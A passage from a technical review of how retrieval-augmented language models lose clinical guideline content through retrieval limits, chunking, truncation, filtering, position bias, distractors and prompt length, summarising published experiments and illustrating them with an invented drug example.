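The obvious remedy is to retrieve more passages. Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, using GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, and the European guideline for hepatitis C. For 25 simulated patients, an answer counted as correct only if it named every suitable drug regimen and no unsuitable one. The median score was 24% without retrieval, 58% with the single best paragraph and 76% with the best ten.

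They also asked 15 open questions, and two panels of four liver specialists graded the answers. The panel from a hospital in Milan judged 60% of answers accurate with one paragraph and 93.3% with ten. The panel of guideline authors judged 81.7% accurate with one paragraph and 91.7% with ten, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Giuffrè and colleagues tried up to 26 paragraphs and found little gain beyond ten. However, they scored answers by their similarity to an expert's in embedding space, and that score may barely change when one recommendation is missing. Their questions also covered only five topics, so ten is not a safe general setting. Retrieving ten passages would raise the ceiling to 1 for the eight-part headache question, but it would also bring in at least two passages that the question does not need, and the tests with BMJ Best Practice show what can happen as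 such text accumulates.

An adaptive *k* retrieves more text for complicated questions than for simple ones. One method in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* has a model choose one to five guidelines for each patient, then choose which condensed sections of each to fetch, such as the treatment pathway or the list of investigations. But the model has to judge how much text it needs before reading it, so a wrong guess recreates the bottleneck.

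### Splitting the question

A system can also divide the question and search for each part separately. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that each search can then target a different aspect of the question, and together the searches gather more complete evidence. This method would suit the invented belmorast question, because a separate search on blood tests would have a good chance of finding the monitoring rule.

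It suits the headache question less well. "What should I do for this patient?" doesn't list separate parts, and a model could divide the question correctly only if it already had good information about what the guideline covers.

The ophthalmology system of Chen and colleagues splits a question into up to three parts and searches 305 guidelines for each. They compared it with GPT-5.2 without retrieval on 78 eye-related prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. On the 16 hardest prompts, the system's answers were more accurate than those of GPT-5.2 (0.66 versus 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but less complete (0.05 versus 0.10). Its answers were also less complete across all 78 prompts (0.46 versus 0.50).

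This result is discouraging because splitting is supposed to make answers more complete, but it does not show that splitting caused the problem. Chen and colleagues tested the system without several other components, one at a time, but never without splitting. When they removed the step that rewrites each part into search terms, completeness on the hardest prompts rose to 0.16, above the score without retrieval. The system also has a filter that discards pages a model classifies as irrelevant. In their worked example, the filter left two of the three parts with no guideline page, and the model answered those parts from its training.

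### Cross-references and whole sections

The concussion guideline already contains many of the links a search would need. Recommendation 3.4 refers to 2.1b for the risk factors, and 3.6 links to the headache section. Software could follow these references from the retrieved passages and add their targets to the context, even when the targets share few words with the question.

Recommendation 4.1, in *Medical Clearance for Full Contact Sport or High-Risk Activity*, gives the criteria for clearing a child to return to sport and refers to recommendation 5.1 for children with complex histories. Recommendation 5.1, in *Domain 5*, is to send a child with multiple concussions to a specialist team. If the retriever returns only 4.1, the model receives the clearance criteria and the reference to 5.1, but not the advice about specialist care.

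Links also have weaknesses. Some run in only one direction, as when recommendation 12.5, in *Domain 12*, points to the clearance criteria but 4.1 does not point back. Numbers also change. The recommendation on risk factors is 2.2 in a 2024 copy of the headache section but 2.1b on the follow-up page, so software that mixed the two versions could fetch the wrong text. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) goes further and stores 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE as a graph, on the grounds that plain splitting cannot capture their logic.

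Retrieving whole sections is simpler. For the headache question, loading the full follow-up page would supply six of the eight recommendations, and following its links would add the other two.

Chong (2026), in *Three Sides of Retrieval*, compared this approach with splitting the question, using staff rules, procurement manuals and similar documents rather than clinical guidelines. The system matched each of 24 questions to section headings and added up to five full pages to the usual passages. A model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.56 with passages alone, 3.85 with added pages and 3.81 with split questions, so the two remedies did about equally well. Completeness reached 4.19 when the system added pages, checked its draft answer for gaps and searched again, but the average response time rose from about one minute to three.

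Chong also describes a "cousin-section gap", in which the answer is split across sections that share a parent heading, such as the guideline's sections on headache and sleep. Whole-section retrieval was meant to close this gap, but on the six questions written to test it, the benefit was small and not statistically significant. The reference answers may also favour the added features, because the system wrote them with every feature switched on before a person checked them for factual errors.

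*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) directly tests an alternative to passage retrieval on clinical guidelines. Its system picks one guideline, gives the model all of it with numbered lines, and has the model return the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Software then copies out those lines, so the model cannot alter their wording. On 96 questions about short guidelines from a London hospital, the system's answers contained 94% of the words in the reference answers and averaged 109 words. The best ordinary retriever, which searched passages averaging 31 words, produced answers that contained 86% of the reference words and averaged 182 words.

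Three clinicians reviewed the line-selection answers and found no major omissions and minor omissions in 8.3%. A different prompt, for the smallest safe set of sentences, led to major omissions in 16.7% of answers. The model had the whole guideline in both cases, so the instruction to be brief caused omissions that better retrieval could not have prevented.

These hospital guidelines average only 746 words, and Ive and colleagues built the reference answers by selecting lines, which suits a system that also selects lines. On NICE guidelines averaging about 5,200 words, line selection with GPT-5-mini still recovered 94% of the reference words, but it returned 441 words on average for reference answers of 28, so a clinician would have to search that text again. The system also assumes that one guideline is enough for each question, so when an answer spans two guidelines, the step that picks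 the document again limits what the system can find.

Google's research system AMIE avoids that restriction by retrieving several complete guidelines and giving the model hundreds of pages at once. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, chose this design partly because errors compound in complex retrieval pipelines. Specialists judged that AMIE's treatment plans followed guidelines in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the visit. The trial compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors, not with a version that retrieved short passages, so it does not show how much the complete guidelines contributed.

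## Text cut short by length limits, passage boundaries and filters

Software can also lose part of a guideline by cutting the text. An embedding model may process only the beginning of a long text. A passage boundary may separate a recommendation from its condition or exception. The prompt may have no room for the last passages, and a filter or rewriting step may remove lines needed for the answer. The remaining text usually still reads well, so the loss is hard to notice.

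### Embedding models that read only the beginning

Many embedding models accept at most 512 tokens, and the software often drops any text beyond that without a warning. Suppose a developer stores the kidney chapter of the belmorast guideline as one passage of 1,400 tokens, with the belmorast row at token 900. The vector then represents only the first 512 tokens, so the row cannot help the chapter match a question about belmorast. The stored passage is still complete, so the language model would receive the row if the chapter ranked high for some other reason.

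Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, measured how large that failure can be. They wrote 639 questions from published case reports on unusual patients, and physicians checked the questions. For each question, a retriever had to find the source report among 53,617. The reports average 2,730 tokens, so a model limited to 512 tokens reads less than a fifth of a report of average length. The alternative was to split each report into overlapping 512-token windows and rank the report by its best-matching window.

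| Handling of the reports | BGE-large: right report first | BGE-large: in top ten | BMRetriever: right report first | BMRetriever: in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 35.2% | 66.0% | 32.2% | 59.9% |
| Split into windows | 62.9% | 86.7% | 60.6% | 82.3% |

Some questions also exceeded 512 tokens, but splitting them raised BGE-large's first-place figure only to 64.3%. The overlap between windows mattered more, since the figure fell to 50.5% when Lee and colleagues removed it by starting each window 512 tokens after the previous one instead of 128. Roughly half of the gain over truncation therefore came from covering the whole report, and half from the overlap.

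Using an embedding model that accepts more text doesn't necessarily improve retrieval. BMRetriever accepts up to 1,024 tokens, but it ranked the right report first for 48.2% of questions with 1,024-token windows and 60.6% with 512-token windows. This is probably because one vector has to represent more subjects when the window is longer.

Missing the report is costly. GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 89.8% when given the source report.

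These documents are case reports, so the figures may not apply to guidelines. A case report describes one patient or a few, so a match anywhere in it is enough to identify the right document. A guideline covers many kinds of patient, so a system that finds the right guideline must still find the right recommendation within it. Developers also usually split guidelines before embedding them, so truncation affects only passages that are still too long, such as large tables. None of the guideline studies described so far measured how much truncation reduces recall.

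### Boundaries between a recommendation and its conditions

Suppose the software starts a new passage every 300 tokens. The sentence "Offer belmorast 10 mg twice a day" occupies tokens 270 to 290 of a section, and "Do not start treatment if serum potassium is above 5.5 mmol/L" occupies tokens 301 to 320. A search for the dose can return only the first passage, which contains no sign that an exception exists. An overlap of 50 tokens would solve this case, because the second passage would start at token 251 and contain both sentences. That overlap would not help if the exception came a page later.

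*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of splitting the same text. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 30 common questions about recovery from nose surgery, using passages retrieved from surgical textbook chapters. The basic method made passages of about 1,000 characters. An adaptive method added sentences to a passage while the subject stayed the same, up to about 500 words, and gave each passage a short generated heading.

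Two doctors rated 4 of 30 answers fully accurate with the basic method and 15 of 30 with the adaptive one. Search recall rose from 0.40 to 0.88. In examples from Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, fixed-length passages cut off details of timing and safety. Another method that grouped sentences by topic separated exceptions from the rules they modify.

The boundaries may not explain all of the improvement. The system retrieved five passages under each method, and 500 words is about three times as much text as 1,000 characters, so the adaptive method could give the model far more to read. Its headings may also have improved the search. The test also used only 30 questions, an old model and no guidelines.

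Masimov and colleagues tested retrieval on European cardiology guidelines, but used it to check answers rather than write them. GPT-5.4 answered questions about the guidelines from its training, and a smaller model compared each claim with five retrieved passages. A manual audit confirmed 59 distinct errors. Over three runs, the checker caught the same number of these, 42, whether tables were mostly kept whole or split into single recommendations.

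Restricting the search to the right guideline and section raised the total to 47. But the software took the section from a label attached to the question, and a clinician's question would not normally include that label. The gain could also be due to chance, since only about one in eight of the errors caught appeared in all three runs.

*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a remedy other than overlap, which is to search small passages for a precise match, then give the model a larger passage that contains it. Another option is to use the surrounding text when computing each passage's embedding. In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026), a comparison on general documents, this helped passages made of single statements the most, but whole paragraphs still ranked slightly better with one of the embedding models.

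### Prompts with no room for the last passages

Suppose a developer limits the prompt to 2,000 tokens. The instructions and the question take 300, and the retriever returns four passages of 600, 500, 500 and 400 tokens. The first three bring the total to 1,900, so the software must drop the fourth or keep only its first 100 tokens. If the fourth passage is the belmorast monitoring rule, the prompt may leave out the potassium test even though the retriever found the rule.

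Lee and colleagues tested two medical models with context windows of about 8,000 tokens. Three average reports and an average question total roughly 8,700 tokens, so many of the three-report prompts probably did not fit. Llama 3-Med42 answered 63.4% of questions correctly with one report and 59.2% with three. OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.6%. Llama 3.3, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens, scored 69.2% with one report and 69.5% with three.

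This pattern is consistent with truncation but does not prove it. MedGemma also has a 128,000-token window, which would easily hold five reports, yet its score dropped from 64.0% with three reports to 59.8% with five. Additional reports can evidently lower scores even when nothing is cut off.

Models with large context windows still need a limit on how much retrieved text they receive. Liévin and colleagues give AMIE, which reads hundreds of pages at once, at most 256,000 tokens from a collection of 10.5 million. This limit excludes whole guidelines rather than just the last few lines, so the choice of guidelines matters more than where the text ends.

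### Filters that keep too little

Some systems use a model to shorten the retrieved text before passing it to the model that answers the question. Suppose the three passages needed for the belmorast question total 900 tokens, and this filter keeps the 40 tokens it ranks as most relevant to the dose. The result might be "5 mg once a day if eGFR is below 30", which is correct but omits the potassium test.

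In the hospital study by Ive and colleagues, asking for the smallest safe set of sentences caused far more omissions than line selection. The wording of the two prompts helps explain why. The line-selection prompt told the model to include a line when unsure. The smallest-set prompt asked for as few sentences as possible, each labelled as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical to safety. The model still left out important sentences, even though it was asked to label the safety-critical ones.

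One question was about treating pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The smallest-set answer gave the main treatment but left out the stomach-protecting drug, the advice on managing stomach side effects, and the cardiology follow-up. Line selection kept all three. However, clinicians noted extra material in 29.1% of line-selection answers, compared with 13.5% of smallest-set answers.

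Ive and colleagues present line selection as an alternative to rewriting, but they compared only methods that return the guideline's own wording. The closest to rewriting was a prompt that had the model copy out the relevant sentences itself. On the short hospital guidelines, the copied answers contained 83% of the words in the reference answers, against 94% for line selection. The copying prompt also asked for the minimum set of lines, so the difference may come from that instruction rather than from the use of line numbers.

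They also tested a two-stage method, in which one model call drafts an answer from memory and a second picks out guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft. On the short hospital guidelines, this method recovered 87% of the reference words, less than line selection. On cancer guidelines from Somerset, which average about 3,150 words and contain more continuous prose, it recovered 64%, compared with 57% for line selection. On the NICE guidelines, it did better than line selection with two of three models.

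Ive and colleagues suggest that a draft guides the model's search of a long document, while line selection suits protocols made up of short instructions. The two-stage method recovered more of the reference words than the smallest-set prompt in every test, which does not support their abstract's claim that multi-stage filtering worsens the trade-off between brevity and omissions. Clinicians did not grade the two-stage answers, so the number of serious omissions in them is unknown.

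Another of their experiments provides the most direct evidence that a filter can remove needed guideline text. Before line selection, an embedding search kept only the sections most similar to the question, which cut the NICE guidelines to about 835 words, roughly a sixth of their length. The table shows the share of medical terms in the reference answers that line selection recovered.

| Guidelines and model | Whole guideline | Selected sections only |
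|---|---|---|
| NICE, DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 73% |
| NICE, GPT-5-mini | 94% | 72% |
| NICE, Qwen3-235B | 85% | 72% |
| Somerset, gpt-oss-120b | 55% | 63% |

Filtering lowered scores by 13 to 22 percentage points on the NICE guidelines but raised them by eight on the Somerset guidelines, where removing distractors apparently helped more than the lost text hurt. For NICE, only the scores for medical terms are usable, because the published word-level scores for the selected sections are identical to those for the whole guidelines, which looks like a copying error.

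Shortening a guideline can help a model if the excerpt keeps the part that answers the question. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, models did better with condensed, structured excerpts than with full guidelines.

### Accurate sentences without their setting

The model can also drop a condition while writing the answer. When Lee and colleagues supplied the correct case report, one recurring error was omitting a required qualifier, condition or component. A model classified the errors, and some of its classifications were checked by hand.

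Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that such omissions can mislead patients even when every sentence is accurate and has a citation. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML gives the example of a search on whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer said that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer coming back. It left out the cited source's statement that the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations.

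Wong and colleagues also ran 178 queries through Google's AI Overview and the search engine Perplexity. Some concerned 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as controversial. When the query was just the condition's name, both systems always mentioned the controversy. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, AI Overview mentioned it in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%.

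Other queries were about the complications of 28 procedures. Only 4% of AI Overview's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included statistics on how common the complications were. AI Overview mentioned the benefits of the procedure in 6% of its answers and Perplexity in 10%, even when the sources emphasised them.

Wong and colleagues found that these systems often left out context, but they did not test what readers understood, so their study does not show how often patients were misled. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. The systems searched the web and date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current tools that search guidelines. The mechanism still applies to guidelines, since a recommendation often depends on a condition in another sentence.

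Wong and colleagues respond to the objection that patients should get links to trusted health sites instead of generated text. They agree that ordinary search is safer than the systems they tested, but argue that patients already use generative AI and may lack the time or knowledge to combine several technical sources.

The other objection is that a system should return only what the user asked for, because someone who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information is patronising and clutters the answer. Wong and colleagues respond that people tend to look for health information that confirms their beliefs, and that showing them contrary information can reduce this bias. This is a reasonable argument for adding context to answers for the public. It is weaker for a doctor with a narrow question, and Wong and colleagues accept that clinicians may need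 separate systems. But answers for both groups should include any condition that determines whether a recommendation applies to the patient.

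## Experiments on long prompts: position, distractors and length

A model can receive the complete recommendation it needs and still leave it out of the answer. Suppose a developer raises *k* from 3 to 10 to get the belmorast monitoring rule into the prompt. The rule is now the tenth passage, seven of the ten passages are distractors, and the prompt is about three times as long. If the model omits the potassium test, the cause could be the rule's position, the distractors or the length. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by changing one and keeping the others as constant as possible.

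### Position

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested language models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. Each prompt contained the answering passage and 9, 19 or 29 other Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. A retriever had ranked the other passages highly for the question, but none contained the answer. Between runs, the researchers changed only the position of the answering passage. They also tested the models with no passages and, as an oracle condition, with only the answering passage. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages.

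| Model | No documents | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answering passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was high when the answer was near the start or end of the prompt and low when it was in the middle, a pattern called the lost-in-the-middle effect. With the answer in the tenth document, the model did slightly worse than with no documents at all.

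For at least one model, Claude-1.3, adding other passages lowered the score more than moving the relevant passage did. Its score differed by only about four percentage points between the best and worst positions. But with the relevant passage in the best position among 19 others, it scored 16 points lower than with that passage alone. The other passages added both distractors and length, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

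Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, looked for the cause in the models' attention. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. In Vicuna, a small open model, documents at the start and end of a 20-document prompt received the highest average weights even after the researchers shuffled them, so the weights depended partly on position. They also depended on relevance, since the document containing the answer received more weight in tenth position than other documents did there.

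Hsieh and colleagues modelled the attention that a document *d* receives in place *k* as a sum, with *ε* for random variation:

$$\text{attention}(d,k)=\text{relevance}(d)+\text{bias}(k)+\varepsilon$$

To remove the bias, they measured the attention that a fixed dummy document receives in the same place and subtracted it. Suppose the belmorast kidney table is in tenth place with an attention of 0.05, and the passage on young people is in first place with 0.08. If the dummy gets 0.02 in tenth place and 0.07 in first, the corrected values are 0.03 for the table and 0.01 for the passage on young people, so the table now ranks higher.

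When the document containing the answer was in the middle of 20, ranking by corrected attention put it in the top three for 68% of questions, compared with 21% for uncorrected attention. The researchers then adjusted the attention weights while the model was writing, which raised accuracy on answers in the middle of the prompt by 6 to 15 points in Vicuna and a second small model. This improvement is stronger evidence for the attention explanation than the matching U-shapes alone, because it came from changing the weights.

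The correction requires an extra run of the model for each place in the prompt and access to the model's internal weights, which companies that sell models through an online interface do not normally provide. It also does not explain where the bias comes from. Hsieh and colleagues suggest the training text, architecture or training procedure as possible sources. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises later work that links the bias to the model's early layers and to the first tokens of a prompt, which attract attention even when they carry little meaning.

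### Position in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with newer models and in several languages. They used 500 questions per language and put the document containing the answer in the same five positions. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
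|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in the 2023 test was 22 points, though on different questions. A two-point gap on 500 questions is about ten answers and could be chance. The effect has therefore nearly disappeared from the larger models in prompts of this kind, at least in English. This fits the children's concussion study, in which GPT-5.2 cited essentially every needed recommendation when given the whole guideline.

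Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test and found worse results in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They put a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a prompt and filled the rest with other text. They varied the type of filler and the length of the prompt separately, with 50 problems in each condition.

Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of maths problems placed at the end of a 64,000-token prompt but 8% of those placed in the middle, when the filler was worked solutions to other maths problems. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, dropped from 100% to 68%. The scores of three other recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, changed by four points or less. But when the filler was unanswered maths problems, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and these three models all did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and the prompt length.

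These figures probably exaggerate the risk for retrieval, because the researchers moved the problem itself, whereas in a RAG prompt the doctor's question can stay at the end while only the evidence moves. A model that receives one unanswered problem among many may solve the wrong one. Two results suggest that this happened. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models came within four points of their normal scores. A developer can avoid most of these errors by putting the question after the passages.

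The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long prompts, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks involving single words and whole paragraphs. When the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on superficial cues such as overlapping words.

Position may matter less still when a real retriever fills the prompt, because a favourable position helps whichever passage occupies it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that the effect is marginal in practical RAG, where distractors are subject to the same bias. Putting the belmorast kidney table first might help the model answer correctly for the woman with an eGFR of 25. But if the retriever ranks the passage on young people first, the model becomes more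 likely to give the wrong dose. The benefit of reordering passages therefore depends on how accurately they are ranked.

### Distractors

A model can usually ignore an unrelated passage easily, because the passage shares few words with the question and contains nothing that looks like an answer. A passage on a similar subject, such as the belmorast section on young people, may contain the right kind of answer, but for a different case.

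Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information*, tested language models on 105 questions about biomedical research. They put the document with the answer in the middle of a prompt and surrounded it either with documents a medical search engine found for the question or with documents drawn at random. The models answered more accurately when the surrounding documents were random.

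Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias appears only when the key document resembles the others. Their test cannot establish this, because they always kept the key document in the middle. Liu and colleagues moved the key document among random ones. All their models scored higher with random distractors than with similar ones, but still had trouble using the whole prompt. Replacing similar text with random text therefore reduces the harm but does not remove the effect of position.

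Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, measured how much random text in the prompt harms models' answers to medical questions. They had GPT-4o write questions with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence" from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. The models then answered these questions with different abstracts in the prompt.

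| Text added to the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| One random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| Up to three abstracts from a PubMed search | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| The correct abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |

The random abstract lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The correct abstract raised accuracy above 90%. This was an easy version of the task, though, because GPT-4o had written each question from that same abstract.

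The GPT-5 figures for added text are extrapolations from 500 questions that GPT-5 had answered wrongly. This sample can show how often an abstract corrects a wrong answer, but not how often a random abstract turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is the harm this test was meant to detect. The GPT-4o-mini figures may have the same weakness because, according to the methods section's general description, the tests with added text used questions the models had failed.

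Even if the small loss is accurate, it is weak evidence about guidelines. A single abstract on an unrelated subject is about the mildest distractor possible, whereas a search within one guideline always returns distractors about the same disease. The closest are often competing branches of one treatment plan, and the tests with BMJ Best Practice examine these.

Text that matches the question but lacks the answer can also be worse than no text. Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice*, used 1,130 questions written by biomedical experts and had a separate model score each answer by how likely it was to imply the expert's answer. GPT-4o averaged 23.9 without retrieval, 18.9 with one snippet that BM25 had found among about ten million abstracts, and 21.5 with ten such snippets. It did better than without retrieval only when given 15 or more, reaching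 27.9 with 20. A single snippet selected by experts was enough to raise the score to 29.3.

Part of the loss came from the prompt, which told the model to answer from the context, so a poor snippet replaced what the model already knew. When asked what the plant compound taraxasterol does in rheumatoid arthritis, the model Mixtral replied that the three retrieved snippets contained no direct information. Without the snippets, it described an anti-inflammatory effect, as the expert had. The scoring treats the refusal as a failure, even though such a reply can be useful to a doctor.

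Vladika and Matthes also report that scores improve up to about 15 snippets and then stall or fall, which they attribute to confusion and the lost-in-the-middle effect. But GPT-4o's score rose slightly from 15 to 20 snippets and fell by only half a point from 20 to 30. They also did not vary the snippets' positions, so the evidence for that cause is weak. The earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues showed a similar plateau. Going from 20 to 50 retrieved documents improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 points, although the retriever was still finding answers to more questions.

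### Length

Adding passages also lengthens the prompt, which may itself harm performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used problems that models can solve easily in short prompts: adding up variables, school maths, multiple-choice exam questions and programming. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of essays between the two.

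In a separate run, the model was asked to copy out the problem, to test whether it could still find the evidence. Only exact copies counted. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems at 30,000 tokens, as well as it did with short prompts, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85% under perfect retrieval.

The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues removed the distraction in stages. They replaced the essays with whitespace, then masked the filler so that the model gave it no attention. To test whether the distance between the evidence and the question mattered, they also moved the two next to each other and put the whitespace before both.

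| Filler, about 30,000 tokens | Difference from the short prompt | Loss of accuracy in the two small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace between evidence and question | Blank text to process, and greater distance | 7% to 48% |
| Masked text between evidence and question | Greater distance only | 7.9% to 50% |
| Whitespace before both | Blank text to process, but no greater distance | Up to 20% |

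These controls make it hard to blame distracting content. They do not quite isolate length, because no test both hid the filler and kept the distance constant. The masked version still increased the distance, and the last version still gave the model blank text to process. Du and colleagues think the likely cause is training, in which models see some positions far more often than others.

The larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school maths, one on the exam questions and none on adding variables. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on school maths. Claude lost 68 points on the exam questions, but this is far out of line with the other results. Claude's published figures on two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a transcription error. The researchers did not run the exact-copying test on the commercial models,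 which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the evidence that performance falls despite perfect retrieval comes from two small models.

An average NICE guideline is roughly 13,000 tokens long, and at that length the two small models had already lost accuracy on most tasks. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patient data therefore has a stronger reason to keep prompts short than one that uses a large commercial model.

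### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy. The model first copies out the relevant evidence from the long prompt. The software then starts a new prompt that contains only the copied evidence and the question, so the model works from a short prompt when it answers.

On school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, recitation raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without the filler. GPT-4o gained less. On the harder of two question-answering tests from the RULER benchmark, its accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. On the easier test, recitation made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

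Recitation works only if the model copies everything it needs. When Du and colleagues tried it with open models on RULER, the models failed to find the right evidence and did worse than without it. Guidelines would test this weakness because their evidence is scattered, whereas the maths problems had all of it in one block at the start of the prompt. If the model recites the belmorast dose and the kidney table but not the monitoring rule, the second prompt won't mention the potassium test. The hospital study's request for the smallest safe set of sentences risks the same kind of omission. It would be safer to have the model copy more than it seems to need, including the headings that show which patients each rule covers.

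### Splitting the prompt into smaller ones

BriefContext, the system that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built, divides the retrieved documents among several shorter prompts. With 16 documents, for example, it could send four prompts of four documents each. For each prompt, the model extracts what is relevant to the question or reports that nothing is relevant. In a final prompt, the model combines the extracts into one answer.

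The extra prompts cost money, so the system first estimates whether they are necessary. It ranks the documents with an embedding model and with BM25, then compares the top of the two lists. If the lists share enough documents, it assumes that the key document is already near the top and uses a single prompt. To measure the overlap, it divides the number of shared documents by the number of distinct documents across the two lists, and it applies a threshold of 0.2. Two top-five lists that share two documents would score 2/8, or 0.25, so the system would not split the prompt. This check caught 93% of the cases in which the key document was badly placed, but only half of its warnings were correct.

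Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the key document in different places and averaged the results. With 16 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 52.0% with ordinary RAG to 58.9% with BriefContext, and Mixtral's rose from 56.4% to 60.0%. When the documents were in the order a real search returned them, the gains ranged from 1.7 points for Mixtral to 10.7 for Llama 2, the weakest of the four models. Medical experts compared answers to 48 open questions and preferred BriefContext for 14 and ordinary RAG for six. The answers to the other 28 were the same.

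Combining the extracts introduces a new kind of error. When different groups of documents led to conflicting answers, the two models selected the right one in about 75% of cases. In one failure, the question was whether specialty drugs are worth their price. One group contained the study with the positive answer, while another contained only loosely related papers and led to an uncertain answer. The final answer was the uncertain one.

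This risk is probably greater with guidelines, because their passages depend on each other. Suppose one group contains the standard belmorast dose and another contains the kidney table. The first extract gives 10 mg twice a day, and the second gives 5 mg once a day if the eGFR is below 30. Both are correct, but the final step has to recognise the second as an exception to the first. The monitoring rule is at greater risk because it never names the drug, so the model may well report it as irrelevant if its group contains no other belmorast passage. Keeping passages from the same chapter together, with their headings, would reduce the problem, but the published tests did not cover this because they used separate research abstracts and textbook passages.

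### Retrieved passages against full patient notes

The experiments described so far mostly used prompts that researchers had assembled. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, used real hospital records. They gave models either all of a patient's notes, only the notes known to be relevant, or the results of a search. The search combined BM25 with embeddings, reranked the results and put the passages in date order. The table shows results for patients with more than 8,000 tokens of notes, on questions that often require several discharge summaries. A language model graded the answers for correctness, and the scores are out of 100.

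| Text supplied | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| Only the relevant notes | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| 5 retrieved passages | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| 15 retrieved passages | 58.1 | 73.5 |
| Whole notes containing the 5 retrieved passages | 72.7 | 68.9 |

Both models did better with only the relevant notes than with everything, so the additional notes hurt performance, whether because of distractors, length or both. A search recovered most or all of that loss, but only with the right settings. Both models did worse with five short passages than with the full notes. Fifteen passages worked well for the larger model but badly for the smaller one, which needed whole notes instead.

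AlMannaa and colleagues found that each model did better with its best retrieval setting than with full notes. They conclude that retrieval outperforms full notes, but they tried six retrieval settings and only one way of supplying the full notes, and a developer would not know in advance which of the six to choose.

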